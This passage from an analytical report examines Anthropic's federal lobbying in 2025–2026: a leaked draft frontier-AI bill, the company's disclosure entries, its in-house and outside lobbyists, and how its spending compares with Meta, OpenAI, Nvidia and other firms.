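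His commitment was narrower than the criticism. More precise wording could make clear that state courts keep their existing powers, which would answer part of Calvin's complaint, but it would not create standards for evaluators, change the test for blocking a model or let Commerce update the rules. If only the preemption section changed, the draft would still be weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the two ways that Hashim considers most important.

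Hashim points out that Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill before a summer of AI incidents and public warnings from company employees. He argues that political support for stronger rules had grown since then, and that passing a weak federal law could use up the chance to pass a stronger one. The draft would also remove state laws, which would stay in place if the bill failed. This weakens an answer Anthropic's supporters could give, that a modest bill with a chance of passing is better than a strong one that fails.

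### From a subject line to an actual request

Because of the leak, readers can compare a real legislative request with the kind of entry that would disclose it. The LDA covers proposals as well as introduced bills, so Anthropic must count its work on the draft as lobbying.

Several entries in Anthropic's April to June report are broad enough to cover the draft's main provisions.

| Provision in the draft | Entry that could cover it |
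|---|---|
| Court approval before Commerce can block a model | Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards |
| Preemption of state laws on frontier AI | The same entry |
| Evaluators who certify themselves | Artificial Intelligence Oversight |
| Security rules for AI companies | Artificial Intelligence, Reliability, Cybersecurity, Infrastructure and National Security |

Anthropic was circulating the draft by mid-October, but it is unclear when it started, and these entries do not show that it was promoting the draft in the spring. A reader could not have guessed the draft's contents from the entries, because a lobbyist could write "Oversight" whether they were asking Congress to license evaluators or asking it not to.

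Anthropic could be more informative without revealing its strategy. An entry such as "draft legislation on evaluating frontier models, blocking their release and preempting state law" would fit easily on the form and follow the official guidance more closely. It would leave out the company's position, but reporters and rival lobbyists would know which questions to ask.

The leaked text is also limited as evidence, because it shows only what Anthropic proposed in writing at one stage. The company's lobbyists may have told congressional staff that some provisions were negotiable, or that it would also accept the FRONTIER Act. First drafts sometimes include demands that the drafters expect to give up. But the draft reveals far more about the company's aims than any entry in its reports, and the public has it only because someone leaked it.

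### The report due in January 2027

Anthropic's lobbying from October to December 2026 will appear in a report due on 20 January 2027. That report should include the cost of any lobbying on the draft after 1 October, including work on the promised revision. If the company began circulating the text earlier, some of the cost belongs in the July to September report.

The January report will also cover the last weeks of negotiations over the defense bill, when Congress was deciding what to do about chip exports and military AI, so a high total could reflect several campaigns.

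The list of offices contacted may reveal more. If Anthropic's lobbyists tried to influence Clayton's assessment of AI risks, the report should list the intelligence director's office. Lobbying Michael in his new role would add the Pentagon. The FTC investigation may not appear at all, because answers compelled by a subpoena do not count as lobbying contacts. Clayton's 120 days end around the beginning of February, so any lobbying on the assessment in the final weeks would not appear until the report due in April 2027.

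## The lobbyists: Anthropic's own staff and the firms it hired

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had seven lobbyists on its own staff and had hired at least eight outside firms since 2023. Its staff lobbyists came about equally from Republican and Democratic offices, but Republican firms received 78 percent of its outside lobbying fees up to September 2025.

### The seven in-house lobbyists

All seven had worked in Congress or the executive branch before they joined. The table combines the past government jobs listed in Anthropic's January to March report with those listed on Legilist for the four people who were already lobbying for the company.

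| Lobbyist | Government posts | Party of past employers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Cimino | House Financial Services Committee, 2007–2012 | Not given |
| Mary Croghan | Housing department, 2019–2021; White House cabinet affairs office, 2020; House committee staff | Republican |
| Leah Graham | White House, from 2003; Commerce Department, 2005–2007 | Republican |
| Justin Maturo | Three House offices between 2011 and 2026; Pentagon, 2024–2025 | Democratic |
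| Benjamin Merkel | Senator Patty Murray's office, 2012–2024; White House, 2024–2025 | Democratic |
| Brian Peters | Representative Jay Inslee's office, from 2001 | Democratic |
| Jared Powell | Chief of staff to two House members, 2021–2025 | Republican |

Cimino, Merkel and Maturo were new in the January to March report. Cimino's entry doesn't specify which party's committee staff he belonged to, and this can't be inferred from the dates because control of the House passed from the Democrats to the Republicans while he was there.

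Merkel worked for Murray, a Washington Democrat, for 12 years, rising from staff assistant to legislative director. Murray chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee when Merkel left to handle Senate relations for President Biden's White House. His background suits a company with an interest in the Energy Department's budget and in defense spending.

Maturo was a special assistant at the Pentagon from May 2024 to January 2025, then deputy chief of staff to Derek Tran, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. He left Tran's office in January 2026 and was lobbying for Anthropic by the end of March. Federal law generally bars senior House aides from lobbying their former boss's office for a year, but they can lobby the rest of Congress immediately. The restriction depends on the aide's salary, which lobbying reports don't include, so the filing doesn't show whether it applied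 to Maturo.

Among the longer-serving lobbyists, Powell has the most recent senior experience in Congress. He was chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and then to a Representative Lee, presumably the Florida Republican Laurel Lee. Legis1 lists him as McMorris Rodgers' chief of staff for 11 years, but his own entry lists a little over three, so the larger number probably covers his whole time in the House.

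Croghan worked in the first Trump administration and later held senior posts on the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Graham held her government posts during George W. Bush's presidency. She handled the Commerce Department's relations with Congress, but that was almost two decades before the department put export controls on Anthropic's models.

### Who worked on what

Anthropic's April to June report lists all seven lobbyists on each of its long pages, which cover the computer industry, science and defense, so those pages don't show who did what. The four short pages list only some of the seven.

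| Subject | Lobbyists named |
|---|---|
| Health care | Cimino, Graham, Powell |
| Consumer safety | Cimino, Graham |
| Energy | Cimino, Maturo, Powell |
| Labor | Cimino, Graham, Maturo, Merkel, Powell |

Powell's assignments fit his career, since the Energy and Commerce Committee deals with both energy and health. Graham and Cimino covered the two bills on children and chatbots. Croghan and Peters appear only on the long pages, so they may have concentrated on exports, procurement or defense. Maturo would be a natural choice to work on the Pentagon dispute, but the defense page doesn't distinguish him from the other six.

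### Rachel Appleton and the party balance

Rachel Appleton, Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, is no longer listed in the company's own filings. The report for October to December 2025 listed five lobbyists and the next listed seven, three of them new, so one of the original five was no longer included. Legilist shows eight people across all of Anthropic's own filings, and Appleton is the one missing in 2026. She may have left the company or just stopped lobbying for it.

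Appleton's past employers were Democratic, including Representative Derek Kilmer and Biden's Justice Department. With her, the team had three people from Republican offices and two from Democratic ones. After the changes in early 2026, it had three of each, plus Cimino.

The Washington Examiner reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". This described the registered lobbyists poorly in late 2025, when Appleton was the only one known to have served under Biden, though Sacks may also have meant policy staff who were not lobbyists. It fit somewhat better after Merkel and Maturo arrived.

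Anthropic may have hired them to prepare for the November midterms, which could change control of Congress, or it may have found more candidates among Democrats who had lost their government jobs in January 2025. The hiring doesn't look like an attempt to please a Republican administration.

Appleton, Merkel, Peters and Powell all worked for members of Congress from Washington state. This may be because Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters there, so aides to the state's members often deal with technology companies, or it may be a coincidence.

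### The outside firms

| Firm | Start of work for Anthropic | Party ties |
|---|---|---|
| Aquia Group | March 2023 | Republican founders |
| Tower 19 | Probably around the start of 2024 | Democratic |
| Continental Strategy | May 2025 | Republican founders |
| Fierce Government Relations | 1 November 2025 | Mostly or entirely Republican |
| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | 17 December 2025 | Two of four lobbyists worked for Republicans |
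| Avenue Solutions | 1 January 2026 | Democratic |
| Navigators Global | By April 2026 | Unclear from its registration |
| Ballard Partners | 9 March 2026 | Republican, close to President Trump |

The starting dates show only when each of the eight firms began working for Anthropic, so some may have stopped before the end of 2026. A firm that loses a client marks its last report for that client as a termination.

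Aquia is the longest-serving firm. It received $620,000 from March 2023 to September 2025, according to Legis1, or about $20,000 a month. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying records, lists $240,000 over four quarterly filings, the latest from January 2026, which is the same monthly rate. Aquia lobbied on AI infrastructure, export controls, procurement standards and the GAIN AI Act. Congress.wiki lists five people at the firm: Austin Agrella, Sarah Rogers Burke, Stoney Burke, Ryan Dattilo and Austin Higginbotham.

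Tower 19 received $220,000 up to September 2025. Its starting date in the table is an estimate based on Anthropic's 2023 lobbying costs. The Washington Examiner puts those at $210,000, and Aquia's usual rate would account for about $200,000, leaving only about $10,000 for a second firm.

Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) covers more issues than most. It lists Trump's AI Action Plan, AI safety, national security and export controls, along with power generation, transmission, permitting and investment in infrastructure. Legis1 sees the hiring as a move from small specialist firms toward the Washington establishment, and says Fierce has "deep bipartisan connections".

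The names on the registration support the first point better than the second. Every past post on it that clearly belongs to one party is Republican:

- Jake Vreeburg was policy director for the House Republican Conference and for Representative Elise Stefanik, and deputy executive secretary of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy.
- Patrick Clifton was a special assistant to Trump from 2017 to 2019.
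- Mike Chappell was a press aide to Roger Wicker, then a House member and now the senator who chairs the Armed Services Committee.
- Kate Hull worked for two Republican senators and was staff director of a Senate subcommittee on aging.
- Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick held posts at the Education Department and in the White House office that deals with outside groups.

Blalock and Chadwick have identical entries for past government service. Someone probably pasted one person's positions into the other's box, though the two may have had the same career. Errors like this help explain why past government service is the least reliable item on lobbying reports.

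Wicker's committee wrote the Senate defense bill, which includes rules on military AI. But Chappell worked for him long before that, when Wicker was in the House, and the registration doesn't list defense among its issue codes. Their connection may therefore have played no part in the work.

Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid listed David Peluso, Adam Hechavarria, Lisa Kountoupes and Lori Denham as its lobbyists for Anthropic. Peluso, like Powell, was chief of staff to McMorris Rodgers. He was also chief of staff to Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. Hechavarria was legislative director for two Republican senators, Todd Young and Kelly Ayotte. Kountoupes and Denham have no posts listed, which can mean that they never held one or left it more than 20 years before they started lobbying for Anthropic.

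The Washington Examiner quotes Avenue Solutions promoting its "well-established relationships with Democratic Members and their staff", built up over three decades. Avenue and Tower 19 give Anthropic access to Democratic offices that the other firms may not be able to provide.

Navigators Global's registration lists Andy Keiser, Christopher Cox, James Carter, Ryan Berger and Sarah Rogers as lobbyists and covers AI policy in general. When Congress.wiki compiled its entry, the firm had filed nothing else and reported no fee. Navigators, Aquia, Fierce and Kountoupes together account for the 20 outside lobbyists named here, nearly three times as many as Anthropic has in-house. Many of them probably spend only a small part of their week on Anthropic.

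### Continental Strategy and Ballard Partners

Continental and Ballard have the closest personal ties to Trump's administration. Carlos Trujillo, who founded Continental, was Trump's ambassador to the Organization of American States. Continental Strategy (2026) lists that post in a report for another client, Puerto Rico's fiscal agency. Katie Wiles, whose mother Susie Wiles became White House chief of staff in 2025, also joined Continental. Neither fact shows who handled Anthropic's account.

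Brian Ballard, a Florida lobbyist, founded Ballard Partners and raised money for Trump's campaigns. Ballard employed Susie Wiles before she joined the White House. He also employed Pam Bondi, whom Trump made attorney general in 2025.

Anthropic hired Continental in May 2025, well before the Pentagon dispute. Its disagreement with the administration over AI regulation was enough reason to want a firm with connections there.

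Continental received $180,000 for May to September, or about $36,000 a month, nearly twice Aquia's rate. Puerto Rico's fiscal agency paid Continental $150,000 for April to June 2026, or about $50,000 a month. A higher fee may reflect better access to the administration or more hours of work.

The timing of Ballard's hiring is much more suggestive. The firm started work on 9 March 2026, the day Anthropic sued over the supply-chain risk designation. Four days earlier, Amodei had said Anthropic would go to court, as Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Deemed Supply Chain Risk By Pentagon, Vows Suit*.

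The simplest explanation is that Anthropic hired Ballard to help get the designation withdrawn. The president can reverse a decision within hours, while a court can take months to strike it down. A lobbyist could also argue that the designation was bad politics while Anthropic's lawyers argued that it was illegal. The timing doesn't prove that motive, however, because Anthropic could have begun talking to Ballard in February, when the Pentagon set its deadline, or earlier and for other reasons.

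The dispute explains the other hires less well. Anthropic hired Fierce, Kountoupes and Avenue between November and January, when its argument with the Pentagon was under way but not yet public. The subjects listed on the Fierce and Kountoupes registrations don't mention the Pentagon or procurement. Anthropic was already hiring more outside firms, and the designation probably led it to hire one more.

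Continental and Ballard report contacts, including with the NSC and the State Department, that do not appear in Anthropic's own filings for the first half of 2026. The NSC is a sensible place to appeal a Pentagon decision, since its job includes settling disagreements between departments. The State Department has a say in export licensing, so a firm could have contacted it about chips or foreign access to Claude.

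Only an outside firm's own filings list the offices it contacted, so one of Anthropic's firms could have approached the Pentagon even though Anthropic's two reports don't list it.

### How much of the total went to outside firms

The Washington Examiner probably counts the firms' fees twice in its quarterly totals, by adding them to Anthropic's own figures, which already include them. If so, subtracting Anthropic's figure from the newspaper's total gives the fees.

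| Quarter | Anthropic's report | Washington Examiner | Implied fees | Share of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | $100,000 | $180,000 | $80,000 | 80% |
| July to September 2025 | $1,010,000 | $1,180,000 | $170,000 | 17% |
| October to December 2025 | $840,000 | $1,100,000 | $260,000 | 31% |

In the last quarter of 2025, outside firms received a little under a third of what Anthropic reported. The $1.1 million may be rounded, in which case the share could be from about 25 to 37 percent.

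A separate calculation gives a similar answer. The Examiner puts Anthropic's spending from 2023 to 2025 at just over $5.1 million. Anthropic's own reports for those years add up to $3.85 million, which leaves about $1.25 million for the firms. Legis1 counts $1.02 million in fees up to September 2025, so the firms must have received roughly $230,000 in the last three months of 2025, or 27 percent of Anthropic's total.

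Anthropic registered on 19 March 2024, so it had less than two weeks of in-house lobbying to report for the first quarter. This helps explain the 80 percent for that quarter.

Anthropic's reported spending fell by 17 percent in late 2025, although fees to outside firms rose by about $90,000 that quarter. By the same calculation, the company's other lobbying costs must have fallen by about $260,000, from $840,000 to $580,000. The number of in-house lobbyists rose from four to five over the same period, so salaries for registered lobbyists can't explain a fall of that size. The cause was probably a less regular expense, such as executives' time, travel or trade association dues, or a change in how the company made its estimate.

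The firms' share is harder to judge for 2026 because both the total and the number of firms grew. If Anthropic had still been paying the firms $260,000 a quarter in April to June, their share of the $1.97 million total would have fallen to 13 percent. To keep it at 31 percent, Anthropic would have had to pay them about $610,000.

### Whether connections buy access

Economists have found good evidence that clients pay for connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the income of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24 percent on average. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful.

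When a senator retires, a lobbyist with ties to that senator loses the connection but still knows how Congress works. If clients were paying only for that knowledge, the lobbyists' income should have changed little, but it fell by about a quarter. The income they kept could reflect skill, expertise or friendships with other people in Congress.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when a politician moved to a different committee, lobbyists who knew that politician tended to follow them to the new subject, whereas an expert in health policy, for example, would be expected to keep working on health. It also found some specialists whom politicians of both parties listened to, but connections raised a lobbyist's earnings more consistently than expertise did.

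If these findings hold for Anthropic, some of the past jobs listed in its filings are worth much more than others. McMorris Rodgers left Congress in January 2025, so Powell and Peluso can no longer offer clients their tie to her, though they will still know people on her old committee. Inslee left the House in 2012. Merkel's and Maturo's former employers are still in office, as are Wicker and Young.

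Few of the posts suggest technical knowledge of AI. The lobbyists had worked on housing, financial services, communications and relations with Congress, among other things. Anthropic already has plenty of employees who can explain how a model works, so it more likely hired these people for their knowledge of Congress and their contacts there.

Access doesn't guarantee a favorable decision. Continental had been working for Anthropic for nine months, and Fierce for almost four, when Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude. Hiring Ballard didn't end the dispute either.

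Ballard may have helped secure Amodei's April meeting at the White House with Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary, which came less than six weeks after the firm started. But there is no public evidence that Ballard arranged it, and the government had its own reasons to ask about Mythos, the subject of the meeting. No one can observe how the administration would have treated Anthropic without its lobbyists.

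The Washington Examiner partly credits Anthropic's lobbyists for the company's legislative victories. Its main example is the 2025 failure of the proposal to block state AI laws. That is weak evidence, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. A company with a handful of lobbyists, opposed by OpenAI and Google, can't have won more than a small share of those votes.

The firms could still be worth their fees. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement alone was worth up to $200 million. If well-connected lobbyists raised the chance of saving a contract of that size by one percentage point, the expected gain would be about $2 million, several times what the company paid all its outside firms in the last quarter of 2025. Outsiders couldn't detect an effect that small.

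### The ordinary defense of the practice

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a company may pay someone to help it do so. Defenders of lobbying say Congress also needs lobbyists' help. One aide may cover technology, health and energy for a member and have two days to form a view on a bill about tracking exported chips. A lobbyist who used to be an aide knows which clause the aide can still change, when the committee will vote and how to explain the problem on one page.

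Personal ties can make that information more reliable. An aide who has known a lobbyist for years can remember whether the lobbyist's earlier claims were true, and a lobbyist has more to lose by misleading an old colleague than by misleading a stranger. Hiring from both parties also means that a company doesn't have to build new relationships whenever control of Congress changes.

The defense is stronger for former officials in general than for a particular official's former aide. Anyone with enough experience in Congress can explain a bill clearly, but the research suggests that clients pay extra for someone who knows the person in charge. A critic of Anthropic's position may be equally well informed but have no former colleague to call. Disclosure is better than secrecy because it lets the public see the tie, but it doesn't help the critic get a meeting.

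## How Anthropic's spending compares with that of other companies

From April to June 2026, Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI or Nvidia, about as much as Oracle, and a third as much as Meta. The table ranks eight companies by their reported spending that quarter. The April to June figures come from The Next Web, and most of the January to March figures come from Axios.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | Change | April to June sum relative to Anthropic's |
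|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | −15% | 3.0 times |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million | About flat | 2.2 times |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | +25% | 1.8 times |
| Microsoft | About $2.4 million | $2.69 million | +13% | 1.4 times |
| Oracle | – | About $2 million | – | 1.0 times |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | +26% | – |
| Nvidia | – | $1.25 million | – | 0.6 times |
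| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | +18% | 0.6 times |

Two of the January to March figures are calculated. Microsoft's is derived from its 13 percent growth, and OpenAI's is the half-year total of $2.22 million in Digi.no minus its second-quarter spending.

SpaceX owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), but the table leaves it out. SpaceX's total would also include lobbying on rockets and satellites, so it would be a poor measure of AI lobbying. Musk's social network X reported spending $190,000 on lobbying from April to June, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

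OpenAI on its own spent $50,000 less on lobbying than Nvidia, although The Next Web's headline said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had outspent Nvidia. Anthropic was probably already outspending Nvidia before April. Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, or about $1.2 million a quarter, and Axios reported that Nvidia's spending held steady in early 2026, when Anthropic spent $1.56 million.

Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying from January to March 2026, almost as much as the $7.38 million Anthropic reported for its first ten quarters combined.

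Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also makes defense contractors a useful comparison. The eight largest spent $19.68 million from April to June, an average of about $2.5 million each, according to The Next Web. Lockheed Martin spent the most, at $4.18 million, and Boeing spent $2.77 million. Anthropic spent about 80 percent of the eight-company average, although those companies depend on military orders far more than it does.

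Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) in the second quarter, including those at outside firms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 111 and Meta had 86. Anthropic had seven on its own staff, and four of its outside firms had named 20 more, some of whom may have stopped working for Anthropic by that quarter.

### Growth

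Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. In the first quarter of 2025, OpenAI spent $560,000 and Anthropic spent $360,000. Anthropic overtook OpenAI that spring and spent $3.13 million over the full year, compared with nearly $3 million for OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending nearly doubled.

Nvidia's lobbying budget grew faster than Anthropic's in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nvidia's budget rose from $640,000 to $4.9 million, almost eight times as much. Anthropic's rose a little more than fourfold. Nvidia had an obvious reason to spend, because US export controls were costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales to China. President Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it in December.

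The older companies show no such trend. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years, according to Digi.no. Google's 25 percent increase in the spring therefore looks like ordinary variation between quarters, so it is weaker evidence of an industry-wide rise than it first appears.

The same dollar increase is also a larger percentage for a company that spends less. Google's spending rose 25 percent, or about $700,000, while Anthropic's rose 26 percent, or $410,000. Meta cut its spending by about $1.1 million in the same quarter, nearly as much as OpenAI spent in total, but still spent far more than any of the others.

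### What the money covers

The large companies lobby on many subjects that have little to do with AI. Axios reports that from January to March, Microsoft's lobbying included tax, digital trade and software patents, and Meta's included data privacy, encryption and the movement of data across borders. Google and Meta both lobbied on copyright and children's online safety.

Anthropic's list is much narrower. Of the 25 entries on the computer-industry page of its April to June report, 23 mention artificial intelligence by name and the other two concern export controls.

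Meta's total is therefore a poor guide to how much more it spends on AI than Anthropic does. If AI accounted for a third of Meta's lobbying spending from April to June, the two companies spent about the same amount on AI. For Google to match Anthropic, the share would have to be 55 percent, and for Microsoft, 73 percent. The actual shares are unknown, and Anthropic may well have spent more on AI policy than some companies with larger totals.

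AI is also hard to separate from other lobbying subjects. A bill on children's online safety can cover both social networks and chatbots, and Meta has both. Axios notes that criticism of Meta's record on child protection clashes with its chatbot plans. Energy policy affects data centers whether they run AI models or store photographs.

The AI companies also lobbied on different subjects. OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic also listed cybersecurity, but not copyright, and had many more entries than OpenAI on chips and military AI. Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied on changes to export-control rules, an issue on which Nvidia and Anthropic have often been opponents. A combined total for "AI companies" therefore includes money they spent working against each other.

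### Published totals that disagree

Several published totals are higher than the sums in the companies' own reports.

| Spending | Published total | Companies' own reports | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October to December 2025 | $1.1 million | $840,000 | Outside firms' fees counted twice |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, April to June 2026 | About $6.1 million (implied) | $4.42 million | Mostly outside firms' fees |
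| Alphabet or Google, April to June 2026 | $5.3 million | $3.57 million | Other companies in the group |
| Microsoft, April to June 2026 | About $3 million | $2.69 million | Possibly the same |

Because of the apparent double counting, the Washington Examiner's figures also understate the fall in Anthropic's spending at the end of 2025. They show the quarterly total falling by 7 percent, while the company's own reports show a fall of 17 percent.

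The gap for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia matters more because it affects the best-known figure for the autumn. POGO put the three companies' spending for July to September at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That implies they spent about $6.1 million from April to June. Nvidia would have to have spent $2.9 million of that, but The Next Web and Issue One both give its spending for the quarter as $1.25 million.

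24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report that cites the official filings, gives a much lower total for the same three companies, nearly $6 million for July to September. If that is the sum of the companies' own reports, POGO's total is too high by a little over $1.5 million. POGO's total for April to June is too high by about $1.7 million.

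The gap was almost the same size in two consecutive quarters, which suggests a difference in method, since a one-off error would be unlikely to recur. Fees paid to outside firms fit this pattern well, because many clients pay a fixed monthly retainer. The fees are also roughly the right size, as the April to June gap equals 38 percent of what the three companies reported, and outside firms received about 31 percent of Anthropic's reported spending in late 2025.

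Amended reports are a less likely explanation, because POGO published its analysis the day after the October deadline, before companies had much time to amend them.

But fees may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic was paying its outside firms about $260,000 a quarter in late 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* suggests that Nvidia paid outside lobbyists roughly $1 million for AI-related work in all of 2025, or $250,000 a quarter. If OpenAI paid a similar amount, the three companies' fees came to less than $800,000 a quarter, about half the gap. Those fees would have had to double by the spring of 2026 to account for all of it, which is possible, since Anthropic alone had hired several more firms by then.

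POGO estimates that the three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The growth is real, but these longer-term totals are probably too high for the same reason.

The lower total also gives a better idea of what Anthropic spent from July to September. According to 24 ore, all three companies spent more than ever before. If each set its own record, Anthropic spent more than $1.97 million, OpenAI more than $1.2 million and Nvidia more than $1.25 million. Subtracting the OpenAI and Nvidia minimums from the total leaves at most about $3.5 million for Anthropic.

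Even the bottom of that range is a new record, set after Commerce lifted its June export-control order. This suggests that the order was not the main cause of the spring increase, although lobbying on the FRONTIER Act and the defense bill could have replaced lobbying on the order. Meta's spending barely changed over the same months. Gold puts it at $5.9 million for July to September, still the most of any big technology company.

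The $5.3 million figure for Alphabet comes from Issue One. Double counting of outside lobbying fees probably doesn't explain it, because Issue One's figures for Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta match those companies' own reports. If Issue One had added outside fees for every company, those figures would also be too high.

More likely, Issue One counted several companies under one parent. Google's $3.57 million would then be part of Alphabet's total, with the rest coming from Alphabet's other businesses, such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Issue One does something similar with TikTok, giving a single total of $1.88 million for ByteDance and the new American-controlled company that runs the app in the United States. Bloomberg Government's analysis also combines three Google entities.

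Both figures for Google are correct if that explanation is right. The $3.57 million is the better comparison for Anthropic, because businesses such as self-driving cars have their own regulators and reasons to lobby. The half-year total in Digi.no supports $3.57 million as Google's own figure, because adding it to $2.9 million gives about $6.5 million.

### Totals for the whole industry

Issue One's broadest total, $41.8 million for January to June 2026, covers 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations. The subheading of the analysis mistakenly assigns the whole sum to April to June. The individual sums in the analysis for that quarter add up to about $21.5 million, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $20 million for January to March.

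The group spent about $3.7 million more than in the first half of 2025, an increase of 10 percent. Most of the increase came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both used to spend very little. Anthropic's spending rose by $2.25 million, about 60 percent of the increase, and OpenAI's rose by roughly $1 million. The other companies' combined spending rose only slightly.

Even so, Anthropic accounted for only 8 percent of the group's total, up from about 3 percent a year earlier.

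The Next Web's total of $21.25 million for April to June is close to Issue One's figure for the quarter only by coincidence, because the two totals cover different companies. The Next Web counts the seven technology companies that investors call the "Magnificent Seven", including Amazon, Apple and Tesla. Issue One's total is too small to include Amazon's $4.36 million, but it does include OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok.

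Bloomberg Government used a different method and put AI lobbying at almost $130 million for 2025. Its analysts searched lobbying reports for keywords and added up the income of outside firms. The fourth-quarter total was a record $37.2 million, up 38 percent from a year earlier.

That method leaves out a lot of money because it excludes companies' own reports, which include the salaries of in-house lobbyists. It also includes a lot of money that has little to do with AI, because it counts a firm's entire fee for a client if the report mentions AI at all. If a hospital chain pays a firm $80,000 to lobby on Medicare payments, drug prices and AI in medical records, all $80,000 goes into the AI total, even if the firm spent only one afternoon on the records.

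The keywords are also broad, including "big data", "robotics", "smart glasses" and "internet of things", so the total covers much technology that few people would now call AI. Bloomberg Government acknowledges that some of the fees may not be for AI work. The estimate is a more reliable measure of how many clients now care about AI than of how much they spend on it. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "Every client has AI embedded now."

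AI developers account for little of the money that outside lobbying firms earn from AI-related work. Bloomberg Government puts those earnings at nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. Anthropic paid its firms about $1.25 million from 2023 to 2025, or about 0.4 percent of that total.

Some spending does not appear in any of these totals. TurbineOne, a defense AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on public messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither company has to disclose the fees.

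Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a different total, $109 million, which covers the technology industry's lobbying on all subjects. Adding it to the $130 million for AI would probably count some of the same money twice.

### Trade groups and other interests

Trade associations let companies lobby together, often without attaching their names to a position. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 from January to March 2026, according to Axios, more than three times the $123,000 it spent a year earlier. By then, data centers had become unpopular with many people living near them. TechNet and NetChoice, which represent technology companies more generally, spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively from April to June.

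Issue One adds the associations' spending to the companies' spending. This counts some of the members' dues twice, but the error is small because TechNet and NetChoice together account for about 2 percent of the April to June total.

Investors in AI companies also lobby. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in many such companies, paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024.

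AI companies' opponents on copyright have comparable lobbying budgets. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Both groups want to stop AI companies from training models on copyrighted work without permission. Bloomberg Government's $130 million figure includes their payments, which is another reason not to treat it as the AI industry's own spending.

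AI safety groups' spending is harder to compare with the companies'. Issue One's total does not include these groups, so it can't show how far the industry outspends them. Many are nonprofits, and those that report under the tax code's broader definition of lobbying may count work that Anthropic would leave out.

### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Anthropic's lobbying has grown quickly, but its sales have grown much faster. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the quarterly revenue that the company disclosed in the filing for its planned stock-market listing. The table's figure for January to March is calculated back from the 144 percent growth that followed.

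| Quarter | Revenue | Lobbying | Lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.01 million | 72 cents |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.8 billion | $1.56 million | 33 cents |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.97 million | 17 cents |

From April to June, Anthropic spent 0.017 percent of its revenue on lobbying, less than a quarter of the 0.072 percent it had spent the previous summer. At the earlier rate, it would have spent about $8.4 million in the quarter, well above Meta's $5.99 million.

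The cost of lobbying depends mainly on how many lobbyists a company employs and how many bills they follow. Neither has to rise with sales, so the low share of revenue doesn't mean that Anthropic was losing interest in Washington. It does show that money isn't what limits Anthropic's lobbying. Matching Meta's spending would cost Anthropic about 52 cents per $1,000 of its April to June revenue.

Anthropic's revenue rose again in July to September, to $17 billion. To keep its lobbying spending at 17 cents per $1,000 of revenue, the company would have had to spend about $2.9 million, which is within the range that the three-company total allows.

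## Political donations outside the reports and the dispute over motive

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, half in February and half in July. That is more than five times the $7.38 million it reported spending on federal lobbying from its registration to June 2026. Its lobbying reports can't include more than a small part of the donations, since the total it reported for January to March was $1.56 million, less than a tenth of the February gift.

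Anthropic's employees have given another $5.29 million of their own money to candidates and groups involved in AI policy, according to *Anthropic*, a page of campaign finance data from Transformer, which covers the politics of AI.

### How the law treats each kind of payment

Lobbying money pays people to influence officials directly. Political donations can pay for messages to the public or for election campaigns, and different laws govern these donations.

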